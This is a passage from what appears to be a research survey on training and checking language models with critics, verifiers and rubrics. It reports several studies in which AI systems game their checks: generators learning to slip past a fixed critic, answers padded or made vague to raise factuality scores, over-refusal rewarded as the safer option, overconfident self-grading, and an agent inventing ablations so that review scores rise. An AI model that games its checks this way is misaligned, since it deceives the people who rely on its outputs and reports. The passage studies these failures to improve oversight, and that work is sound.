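None of these experiments compares a Critic that can read the sources with one that can't, a comparison Waites's design still needs. The closest experiments hide other information. Nomad hides the explorer's citations and reasoning from its verifier, but the verifier can search the same sources. Nomad's component tests change the models and the way it generates hypotheses, so they don't measure the effect of hiding the citations. Gosmar and Dahl stopped telling the judge which agent had written each response, but they changed the rest of the instructions at the same time.

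The best evidence is for changes that help the checker find errors. Measured against human labels, better instructions and a more capable judge clearly improved error detection, and mixing two models improved it slightly. Watts and Sokol greatly reduced errors in the finished output by rejecting and regenerating answers, but they tested this on only two narrow tasks. Evidence that a checker improves longer texts is weaker, because Wan and colleagues relied on models to score the revised summaries.

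Their material would suit an experiment that makes the missing comparison. The same generator could revise each meeting summary with the same verifier, which would always have the transcript. One group of critics would also have it, and the other would have only the summary. People could then count unsupported sentences in the final versions and rate how well each summary worked for someone who hadn't been at the meeting. If Waites is right, the critics without the transcript should be better at noticing when a summary leaves out something its reader needs.

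## Training the generator and the critic against each other

Training on critiques changes a model's weights, so the effects remain after the loop ends. A generator trained against a corroborator might leave invented attendance figures out of next month's library brief even if nobody checks the brief.

Bad habits carry over in the same way. If the corroborator used in training catches wrong figures but lets vague claims through, the generator can learn to write "visits rose sharply" where it used to write "34 per cent", and it will keep doing so for every user after training ends. Developers can't find such a habit by reading the model's weights, whereas a person could find the exploit in Wahi's legal system by reading the saved instructions.

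Many of these systems train with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs only pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one better than the other. For a better output $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the better output becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Both texts already exist when the update happens, so no gradient has to pass through the words or the critic. That was the obstacle to training text generators like generative adversarial networks.

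### One suspected error at a time

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use this method to train a generator and a critic together. (The name is short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, and a preprint appeared in November 2025.) They start from tasks with many requirements. Every claim in a biography has to be true, and a program has to handle every possible input. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ for prompt $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. The output meets all its requirements exactly when the smallest of these values is 1, so the generator $\pi^g$ should maximise

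$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi^g}\left[\min_{c\in C(s)} R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where $C(s)$ is the full set of requirements. Finding the minimum would normally mean checking them all. An eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, contains about 34 separate facts, and a program can have infinitely many inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the search with a critic $\pi^c$ that names the requirement the output is most likely to violate:

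$$\max_{\pi^g}\,\min_{\pi^c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi^g,\,c\sim\pi^c}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

If the critic always picks a false fact when there is one, checking that fact gives the same verdict as checking all 34. A biography with 33 true facts and one false one scores 0, whereas an averaging verifier like Nomad's would give it 0.97. But a real critic will sometimes pick a true fact from a flawed biography, and the generator then gets a full score.

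The preprint, *RLAC* (2025), prints the critic's prompt, which contains a short biography of Albert Einstein as an example. The second of its four sentences gives his birthplace as New York City. A training step on this biography would go as follows:

1. The critic returns a brief reason (Einstein was born in Ulm), the number of the faulty sentence, and the disputed claim in at most eight words.
2. A verifier, which the paper calls a validator, confirms that sentence 2 really makes this claim. Without this check, the critic could win by disputing something absurd that the biography never said.
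3. The verifier looks the claim up with part of FactScore, a program that checks single facts against Wikipedia, and finds it false.
4. The critic receives 1 and the generator 0. If the claim had been true, the generator would have received 1 and the critic 0.

One confirmed error is enough, so nobody has to check the example's first sentence, which wrongly credits Einstein with discovering the photoelectric effect. Heinrich Hertz observed the effect in 1887, and Einstein later explained it.

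The generator writes ten biographies of each person. If six survive the critic's challenge and four fail, each training pair consists of one survivor, marked as better, and one failure. The critic also flags several claims in each biography as false, and learns to prefer flags that the verifier confirms over flags on claims that are true or don't appear in the text.

### Results on biographies and programs

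Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on those of 50 others. They compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every training biography, and with ArmoRM, a model that predicts a quality score without looking anything up. The table gives averages for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactScore here is the share of facts that are correct.

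| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The clearest result is that RLAC used fewer checks, 76,800 against 5.7 times as many for FactTune-FS. With 120 people, ten biographies each and four proposed faults per biography, a round takes 4,800 checks, so RLAC's total corresponds to 16 rounds. The two methods are close in accuracy. RLAC's biographies contained on average 0.8 fewer wrong facts and 0.8 fewer correct ones than FactTune-FS's.

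FactScore both supplied the verdicts in training and measured the result, much as Perspective did in the 2023 toxicity test. This gives RLAC and FactTune-FS an advantage over ArmoRM, which never trained on FactScore's verdicts, but not over each other.

For programs, the critic writes one test input that it predicts the program will mishandle. The verifier runs the program and a reference solution on this input and compares their outputs. The critic doesn't state the correct output, so it can't win by stating a wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote the reference solutions, and the team kept only those that passed nearly all of the data set's own tests.

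RLAC raised one model's average score on several programming benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 per cent, and that of a second model, already tuned to follow instructions, from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran all the existing tests reached 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training and the other method ran about 7.86 million, but much of this difference comes from RLAC training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. RLAC ran about 96 tests per problem and the other method about 357, so choosing tests with a critic reduced the number per problem by a factor of nearly four.

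### What happens if the critic doesn't learn

The preprint also reports runs that kept the critic's weights fixed while the generator trained, and runs that replaced the verifier's verdicts with random ones. The figures below match the preprint's results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
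| Critic learns | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The fixed critic produced the highest FactScore, but partly by making the biographies less informative: they had nearly two fewer correct facts each than with no training, while those from the generator with a learning critic had two more. *RLAC* calls the fixed critic's score superficial, which seems fair for a reader who wants to learn about a person's life. For a reader who cares only about errors, though, the fixed critic did best, because its biographies had the fewest wrong facts of the four, at 3.77 each.

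The critic's record during training is better evidence that the generator was learning to get around it. As training went on, about 81 per cent of the facts that the fixed critic disputed were true, compared with about 60 per cent for the learning critic by round 16. A better generator also raises this share, because it leaves fewer errors to find. But the biographies in the table had similar shares of wrong facts under both critics, so better writing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

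The same thing happened with programs. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent, and its tests became small variations on earlier ones. For a learning critic, the share stayed above 39 per cent. The effect on the programs is less certain. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score rose from 91.5 per cent to 92.1 with the fixed critic (one more problem solved) and to 93.3 with the learning critic (three more).

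When the verifier's verdicts were random, the generator ended up slightly worse than with no training, so competition between the two models does not by itself make the generator more accurate. Even with a working verifier, Qwen3-8B's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 early in training, while the critic was still too weak to find real mistakes.

### Criteria that change during training

Several systems from 2026 apply the same idea to tasks that have no outside check, such as Wikipedia or a test run. They score responses against a *rubric* (a list of criteria) and change it as the generator improves.

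The way many of these models train makes a fixed list less useful over time. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the update depends on how far each response's reward $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

If all the responses meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every $R_i$ and to the average, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rubric for this reason, mainly for writing video scripts. But such a criterion may still be useful. If the developer deletes "names its sources" because every response now does so, the rubric no longer penalizes the generator for leaving them out again.

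Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026) also warn in *SibylSense* that fixed rubrics can drift and allow reward hacking. They alternate between training a model to satisfy the current rubric, which shows what the rubric fails to capture, and updating a memory of tested criteria. A second model, whose weights never change, consults this memory when it writes new rubrics.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer too. It rewards the writer partly for rubrics that spread the scores across a group of answers, since a rubric that gives every answer the same score provides no training signal. An irrelevant criterion, such as requiring an even number of words in every paragraph, could also spread the scores, so *EvoRubrics* also rewards rubrics that agree with human preferences.

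In *EvoRubric* (2026), a different system with a similar name, a single model writes both the answers and the criteria. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, checks whether each criterion is valid, and another frozen model grades the answers. The frozen copy can't change with the generator, but it keeps any blind spots it started with, and nothing outside the loop corrects them. The paper reports better results than fixed rubrics on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

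Other work trains only the critic. *Critique-RL* (Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports gains with the small model Qwen2.5-7B of 9.02 per cent on tasks like those in training and 5.70 per cent on other tasks.

### Checking the verifier's own claims

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains a verifier and a generator for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The verifier learns from graded proofs, and the generator learns from the verifier. As the generator improves, its proofs become new training material for the verifier. Unlike the generator and critic in RLAC, the two don't compete for a reward.

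Mathematicians graded the first set of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or omissions received 0.5, and one with a fatal error received 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives its own grade $s'$. If the mathematicians' grade is $s$, its reward for accuracy is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward does not depend on the list of faults, so a verifier could receive the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly while reporting an error that does not exist. A generator that followed such a report would rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

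DeepSeek's researchers closed the loophole with a second check, which they call *meta-verification*. Mathematicians scored some of the verifier's reports, and the team trained a model on those scores to judge whether the reported faults are real and justify the verifier's grade. They multiply the verifier's reward by this model's score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so an accurate grade supported by an invented fault can earn nothing. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Because the verifier had just been trained to raise that score, new scores from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

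### Rewards for an accurate self-assessment

The generator had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made the assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, then a review of it that ends in a grade $s'$. The verifier grades the proof $s$, and the meta-verification score for the review is $R_{\text{meta}}$. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

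$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier grades a proof with a fatal gap 0. If the generator claims the proof is complete, its reward is $0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times (1-1) = 0$. If it grades the proof 0 and describes the gap accurately, its reward is $0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.24$. The table gives the other combinations, with a full meta-verification score throughout.

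| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In each row, the accurate claim gets the highest reward. Repairing a flawed proof gets a higher reward than accurately reporting its faults, so training encourages the generator to fix the faults it can.

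A reward based only on the final answer gives no partial credit. Giving up earns nothing and a guess might earn full marks, so guessing is never worse than giving up. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models search for an answer that checks out instead of deriving it, but leaves the training experiment that would test this to later work.

DeepSeek's formula still leaves room for overconfidence. Suppose the generator's proof has a probability $p$ of receiving 1 and otherwise receives 0. Claiming success earns $p$ on average, while admitting failure earns

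$$0.76\,p + 0.24\,(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.52\,p$$

Claiming success earns more than admitting failure whenever $p$, the probability that the proof is correct, is above 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, claiming success earns 0.60, admitting failure earns 0.55, and hedging with a claim of 0.5 earns 0.58. The reward therefore favours the most likely verdict over an honest statement of doubt, so the generator does best by claiming complete success even when the proof has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Penalising the square of the error would instead favour reporting the probability itself, but the generator would then need more than three grades to choose from.

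The formula also measures accuracy against the verifier's grade, which may be wrong. If the generator has found a fatal error that the verifier misses, the verifier's grade is 1. The generator then receives a reward of 1.00 if it says nothing and 0.76 if it admits the error. Training on this reward teaches the generator to predict the verifier's grade, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

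The prompt may also have improved the generator's self-assessment, though the researchers do not report how much of the improvement came from the prompt and how much from the reward. The prompt says that "it's totally ok to faithfully present the issues" the generator can't resolve, and that a wrong solution presented as correct is the worst possible response. Jr. AI Scientist's writing guide, by contrast, told its agent to leave out any limitations section.

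### Successive revisions and contest results

The researchers tested repeated revision on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it wrote a proof, then assessed and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect grade or reached a limit on the number of versions. As that limit rose from one to eight, the average quality of the final proofs improved substantially. The proofs the generator graded highest also scored well above average, so its grades were a useful guide to quality.

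DeepSeek's own verifier graded each of these proofs 32 times, and the majority grade counted. The generator had trained against that verifier, so some of the improvement could be the generator getting better at satisfying it. In another test, on problems from three contests, mathematicians graded the best proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

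| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam paper, and the best human score was 90. These grades show that the proofs were good, but not how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the researchers did not run the same search with a generator trained without it. Huang and Yang's pipeline also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, without any further training of the models it used.

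The contests offer some evidence about the generator's honesty. On problems it failed to solve completely, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. The reward was meant to produce this behaviour, but the paper doesn't give a count, so the claim is hard to weigh.

Another risk comes from automated grading, which entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. To avoid paying mathematicians to grade every new proof, the researchers had the verifier write several reports on each one and used meta-verification to check the faults they identified. If enough of the reports giving the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no faults were confirmed, it received 1, the top grade. A proof with an error that every report missed would therefore enter the training data marked as perfect, and the next verifier would learn to accept that error. The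 researchers say the automated grades agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, but they give no figures.

### Training on written critiques of factual claims

In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a generator on texts that it has revised in response to critiques. Their evaluator, FENCE, takes a single claim and a source document, writes a short critique, then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.

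To train the critic, researchers had a larger model write a critique and a label for each of a set of claims that people had labelled. They kept the critique only if the two labels matched. On a benchmark of ten data sets, the underlying model, Llama 3 8B, had a balanced accuracy of 66.4 per cent without this training and 71.8 per cent after training on the labels alone. Adding the critiques raised it to 73.7 per cent, and adding documents found by search tools raised it to 74.7 per cent, just below GPT-4's 75.3 per cent.

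FENCE then checks the generator's own biographies. In one example, a biography gives the wrong birth date for Ted Thompson, an American football executive, and the critique supplies the right one. Before correcting such an error, the program prompts the generator to judge whether the disputed claim is true, without showing it any sources. If the generator answers "unknown", the program deletes the claim. Otherwise the generator corrects it. The program deletes these claims because training a model to state facts that its earlier training barely covered may also teach it to state plausible guesses.

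After training on the revised texts, Llama 3 wrote biographies with an average of 20.40 correct facts, up from 17.83, and 10.79 errors, down from 17.16. The deletion rule made only a small difference, since 65.4 per cent of facts were correct with it and 64.4 per cent were correct when every error was corrected, including those about obscure facts. More rounds of revision kept making the training texts more accurate, but the trained generator stopped improving after the third round.

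A more recent system, *CriticGen* (2026), also learns from written feedback without a reward. It trains on examples that each contain a score, the reason for the score, a suggested revision and the rewritten answer.

### Whether the text gets truer or just safer

After training, Xie and colleagues' generator wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones, and it more often refused to write about obscure people at all. Most of this change looks like appropriate caution, because the generator made fewer errors at every level of fame and gave more correct facts overall. However, Xie and colleagues didn't test how many of the refusals were about people the original model could have described correctly.

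A model can also raise its score by being too cautious. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that work with both images and text. It describes training that led models to refuse harmless requests because the reward made refusing safer than answering. Other models settled on a template that scored well for any input.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, provide the most direct evidence on long factual answers. (This is a different Chen from the one who ran the coding experiments with faulty tests.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards. A program called VeriScore splits an answer into claims and looks each one up on the web. If it finds $T$ claims and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward for accuracy is $F/(T+1)$. A second reward, for detail, grows with $\log(1+F)$. A third, for relevance, adds a fixed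 amount if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The preference column in the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
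| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, relevance and a little detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Accuracy, relevance and more detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In Chen and colleagues' results, the number of supported claims rose with the accuracy reward alone, although they warn that such a reward leads to short answers because it is much easier to state one true fact than fifty. This may be because the reward divides by $T+1$, which gives 0.50 for a single true claim and 0.90 for nine, and so lowers the score of very short answers. Answers did become shorter in an earlier stage, in which the model imitated the most accurate of its own ten answers to each question. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent in that stage, but their number fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

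The accuracy reward also led the model to pad its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant, which the factual measures could not detect. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer gets a high VeriScore because nearly everything in it is true. Adding the reward for detail made the padding worse. The answers in the third row of the table are the most accurate, but they lost the most comparisons because of this padding.

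The relevance reward largely fixed the problem but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Language models made all of these judgements, and Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation. They used different judge models for training and for the final comparison, which makes the result less circular than if one judge had done both.

None of these experiments measures vagueness. RLAC's critic looks for the error that is easiest to verify, so a generator could avoid detectable errors by writing that Einstein was born in Europe instead of naming Ulm. FactScore would presumably count either answer as one correct fact.

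## What moves an output towards honesty or away from it

The table compares the main cases. "Refusal" here covers any output stating that all or part of the task could not be done. The last three rows concern training, where the checker's verdict is used as a reward.

| Case | What the checker could see | Score or gate | Could a refusal pass? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waites's writing system, search transcript | Corroborator: draft and sources. Critic: draft and task | Gate, then a score with a threshold | Yes, with alternatives, but a plain admission did not get through | Fabrication gave way to an honest refusal |
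| College essays, Pan and colleagues | Essay, rubric and earlier rounds | Score | The loop had no place for one | With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while human scores fell in the last round |
| Anthropic's application harness | The running application and its database | Minimum score on each criterion | Not reported | The evaluator found broken functions, and the generator rebuilt them |
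| Jr. AI Scientist | The manuscript only | Score | Only as a last resort | The writing agent invented ablations, and review scores rose |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | The whole proof | Gate | Yes, as "No solution found" | 137 of 200 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed |
| Nomad | The claims, and a search of the same sources | Average score with a minimum | The system could return nothing | An untested inference passed along with the facts behind it |
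| RLAC, biographies | One disputed claim, checked against Wikipedia | Gate | Not tested | Wrong facts per biography fell from 11.97 to 3.03 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The proof and the generator's review of it | Score | Admitting a flaw earned partial credit | The generator typically reported the real faults in its failed proofs |
| Llama 3.1, accuracy reward | Each claim, checked against the web | Score | Not tested | Answers became more accurate but contained more padding |

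The essay judge and Jr. AI Scientist's reviewers had only the text, so a draft could score higher without being better or more honest. But access to the evidence did not guarantee a good result. Aletheia's verifier had the whole proof and the agent could give up, yet most of the answers that people could grade were wrong.

These cases used different models on different tasks, so the table can't show how much each feature contributed. Three small mathematical models help explain the pattern, though they use invented numbers and each leaves out a good deal.

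### Repair and damage

Suppose each round of revision fixes a wrong draft with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If $x_t$ is the share of right drafts after $t$ rounds, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-b)\,x_t + g\,(1-x_t)$$

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that $g(1-x) = bx$. This happens at

$$x^* = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

With $g = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ the limit is 75 per cent, and each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to it.

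| Rounds of revision | Starting from 50% right | Starting from 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The same feedback therefore helps a weak generator and harms a strong one. Another round raises the share of right drafts only if $g/b$ is greater than $x/(1-x)$. GPT-4 did not meet this condition in the 2023 experiment on school mathematics.

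Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive and test this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They write $CS$ for $g$ and $CL$ for $1-b$, the chance that a right answer survives. They estimated both from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted real runs well across eight models and eight data sets, though the models are now old.

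The limit that Yang and colleagues call an upper bound caps accuracy only when accuracy starts below it. In another test, they set the share of correct first answers for Llama 3 8B at values from 0 to 100 per cent. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, so it fell in the runs that began with every answer correct.

The limit depends only on the ratio of $g$ to $b$, so halving the damage raises it from 75 to 86 per cent, just as doubling the repairs would. A developer could therefore gain as much from preventing false rejections, which lead the generator to change correct text, as from making the critic better at finding errors. If a perfect verifier stops the loop as soon as a draft is correct, $b$ is zero and the share of correct drafts tends to 100 per cent. Yang and colleagues confirmed this case too, but their program needed the correct answers to determine when to stop.

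Their experiments covered only self-correction without outside feedback. They also gave the model only its latest answer, so that the chances of repair and damage would not depend on earlier rounds. Waites's Composer reads the comments from every round, so its $g$ and $b$ could change as comments accumulate.

Average rates can also give the wrong limit. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $g = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and half are hard, with $g = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. If half the first drafts of each kind are right, the average rates in the first round are again 0.3 and 0.1, and the formula gives 75 per cent. But accuracy tends to 100 per cent on the easy tasks and 33 per cent on the hard ones, so the true limit is 67 per cent. Yang and colleagues checked whether the average rates drift in this way for Llama 3 8B and found that they stayed nearly constant.

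The formula also treats a draft as simply right or wrong, whereas in a long document one error can lead to others. Cai and colleagues describe this with a second equation, given here for an error that a single number can measure:

$$e_{t+1} = J_t\, e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $J_t$ is the factor by which the next step multiplies it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. If every step adds one unit of error and $J_t$ is always 0.5, the total settles at two units. If $J_t$ is always 1.5, the total passes 13 units by the fifth step and keeps growing. Cai and colleagues offer the equation as an aid to analysis and do not measure $J_t$ in any system. Still, the equation suggests why starting again, as Aletheia does after a critical flaw, can work better than patching a draft whose later steps depend on the mistake.

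### Resubmission

A verifier that works as a gate adds another way to fail, because the loop ends when a draft passes, even if the draft is wrong. Suppose the generator fabricates every time and the verifier misses 10 per cent of fabrications. If the tries are independent, the chance that a fabrication passes within five of them is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

The chance of at least one acceptance is 65 per cent within ten tries and 88 per cent within twenty. One acceptance is enough to release a draft here, whereas the proof pipeline required five consecutive passes, so a single rejection was enough to stop one.

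As with repeated checks of a proof, the 41 per cent figure assumes that each verdict is independent of the others. If the verifier always gives the same claim the same verdict, resubmitting a fabrication leaves its chance of passing at 10 per cent. Feedback could also push the chance above 41 per cent by revealing what the verifier detects. If the miss rate rose by five percentage points after each rejection, from 10 to 30 per cent, a fabrication would pass within five tries 68 per cent of the time.

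Most generators also write some good drafts. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is right and $m$ the chance that the verifier misses a wrong one, and suppose it accepts every right draft. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{p + (1-p)\,m}$$

For a single task, this share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts produce more accepted outputs without making them more reliable. Across a mixture of tasks, the share gets worse as attempts increase. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks, on which 90 per cent of drafts are right, and 50 hard ones, on which 1 per cent are right, with $m = 0.1$ for both.

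| Tries allowed per task | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 5.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 51.5 | 20.5 | 28% |
| No limit | 54.0 | 46.0 | 46% |

Easy tasks pass almost at once, so the later tries are mostly on hard tasks. The second to fifth tries add 6 correct outputs and 15 wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and judged correctness with much larger sets of hidden tests. On HumanEval, each model wrote at least 200 solutions per problem. One problem asked for a function that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained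 only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that failed the hidden tests. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs. Part of the pattern would appear even if the verifier missed the same fraction of every model's errors, because wrong outputs make up a larger share of what the verifier accepts from a generator with a smaller $p$.

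They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

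Later work supports the basic result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false positives on extended versions of the same two benchmarks and on a third, CodeContests. Its prediction method also allows for correlated errors, including those between repeated calls to the same verifier, so it does not need the independence assumption behind the 41 per cent figure. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses approximately correct verifiers mathematically and finds that the shortfall depends on what the generator is likely to propose as well as on the verifier's errors. Both results are reasons to stop early on tasks with little chance of success. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), concentrating attempts on solvable inputs also saved computation, because inputs with low pass rates produced longer outputs.

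A well-built gate can keep the number of bad outputs low even when cheating would help the generator succeed. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a generator reword programming problems for up to ten rounds, until a panel of models could no longer solve them. The easiest way to do this would have been to make the problem faulty. Their gate therefore ran a reference solution on every example in the new wording and required a model outside the panel to solve the reworded problem. A separate verifier scored qualities such as clarity, but a high score could not make up for a failed check.

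Human annotators then read 480 of the accepted problems and judged 20 (4.2 per cent) to be unfaithful to the original. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20. If the rate was the same among the unsampled problems, nearly 70 more unfaithful ones remain in the benchmark, although the paper states that the gate guarantees every rewrite keeps its answer. The team did not run the loop without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

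### What can pass

When a task has no correct answer, the generator can only fabricate an answer or refuse. Which of these the loop releases depends on how easily each passes the critic and verifier.

Suppose the generator fabricates in 80 per cent of drafts and refuses in the rest. The corroborator misses 10 per cent of the fabrications, and the critic passes all of those. The corroborator lets every refusal through to the critic, which passes a share $r$ of them. If $f$ is the share of drafts that fabricate and $m$ is the corroborator's miss rate, the share of fabrications among accepted outputs is

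$$\frac{f\,m}{f\,m + (1-f)\,r}$$

If the critic passes 2 per cent of refusals, fabrications make up $0.08/(0.08 + 0.004)$, or 95 per cent, of the drafts that pass. If it passes 80 per cent of refusals, the share is 33 per cent. If feedback also cuts fabrication to 20 per cent of drafts, the share falls to 3 per cent. The table also covers a loop that stops after five drafts and a version with a much better corroborator.

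| Setting | Fabrications among accepted outputs | Tasks ending in an accepted fabrication | Tasks ending with no accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic passes 2% of refusals | 95% | 34% | 64% |
| Critic passes 80% of refusals | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| As above, and only 20% of drafts fabricate | 3% | 3% | under 1% |
| Critic passes 2% of refusals, corroborator misses only 1% of fabrications | 67% | 4% | 94% |

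The critic's influence looks different in the second and third columns. When the critic accepts refusals, the share of fabrications among accepted outputs falls by almost two thirds, mostly because more honest outputs are accepted. The number of tasks that end in a fabrication falls by only about a quarter. That number falls further when the generator itself fabricates less.

A better corroborator prevents nearly all the fabrications without any change to the critic. But 94 per cent of the tasks then produce no output, and the user doesn't learn why. Two thirds of the few remaining outputs are still fabrications, because the loop also blocks almost every honest draft.

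The third row is somewhat optimistic because it applies the effect of feedback to the first draft. If 80 per cent of first drafts are still fabrications and only later drafts improve, about 10 per cent of accepted outputs are fabrications. All the rows also assume that the corroborator accepts refusals, but it may not have accepted the plain admission in Waites's case.

Waites's search-transcript case fits the third row best, because the critic accepted a refusal and the generator stopped making things up. In Jr. AI Scientist, no corroborator ran after the last review and the instructions discouraged admitting a gap, so $m$ was close to 1 and $r$ was low.

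### Grading that rewards guessing

This calculation holds even if the generator isn't optimized for a high score, because the loop releases whatever passes. The same comparison applies to a model that developers train or select for its scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

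Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Admitting ignorance is then never the best choice, as with training rewards based only on the final answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading scale an admission might score lower than an answer rated "fair" that contained invented facts.

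They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

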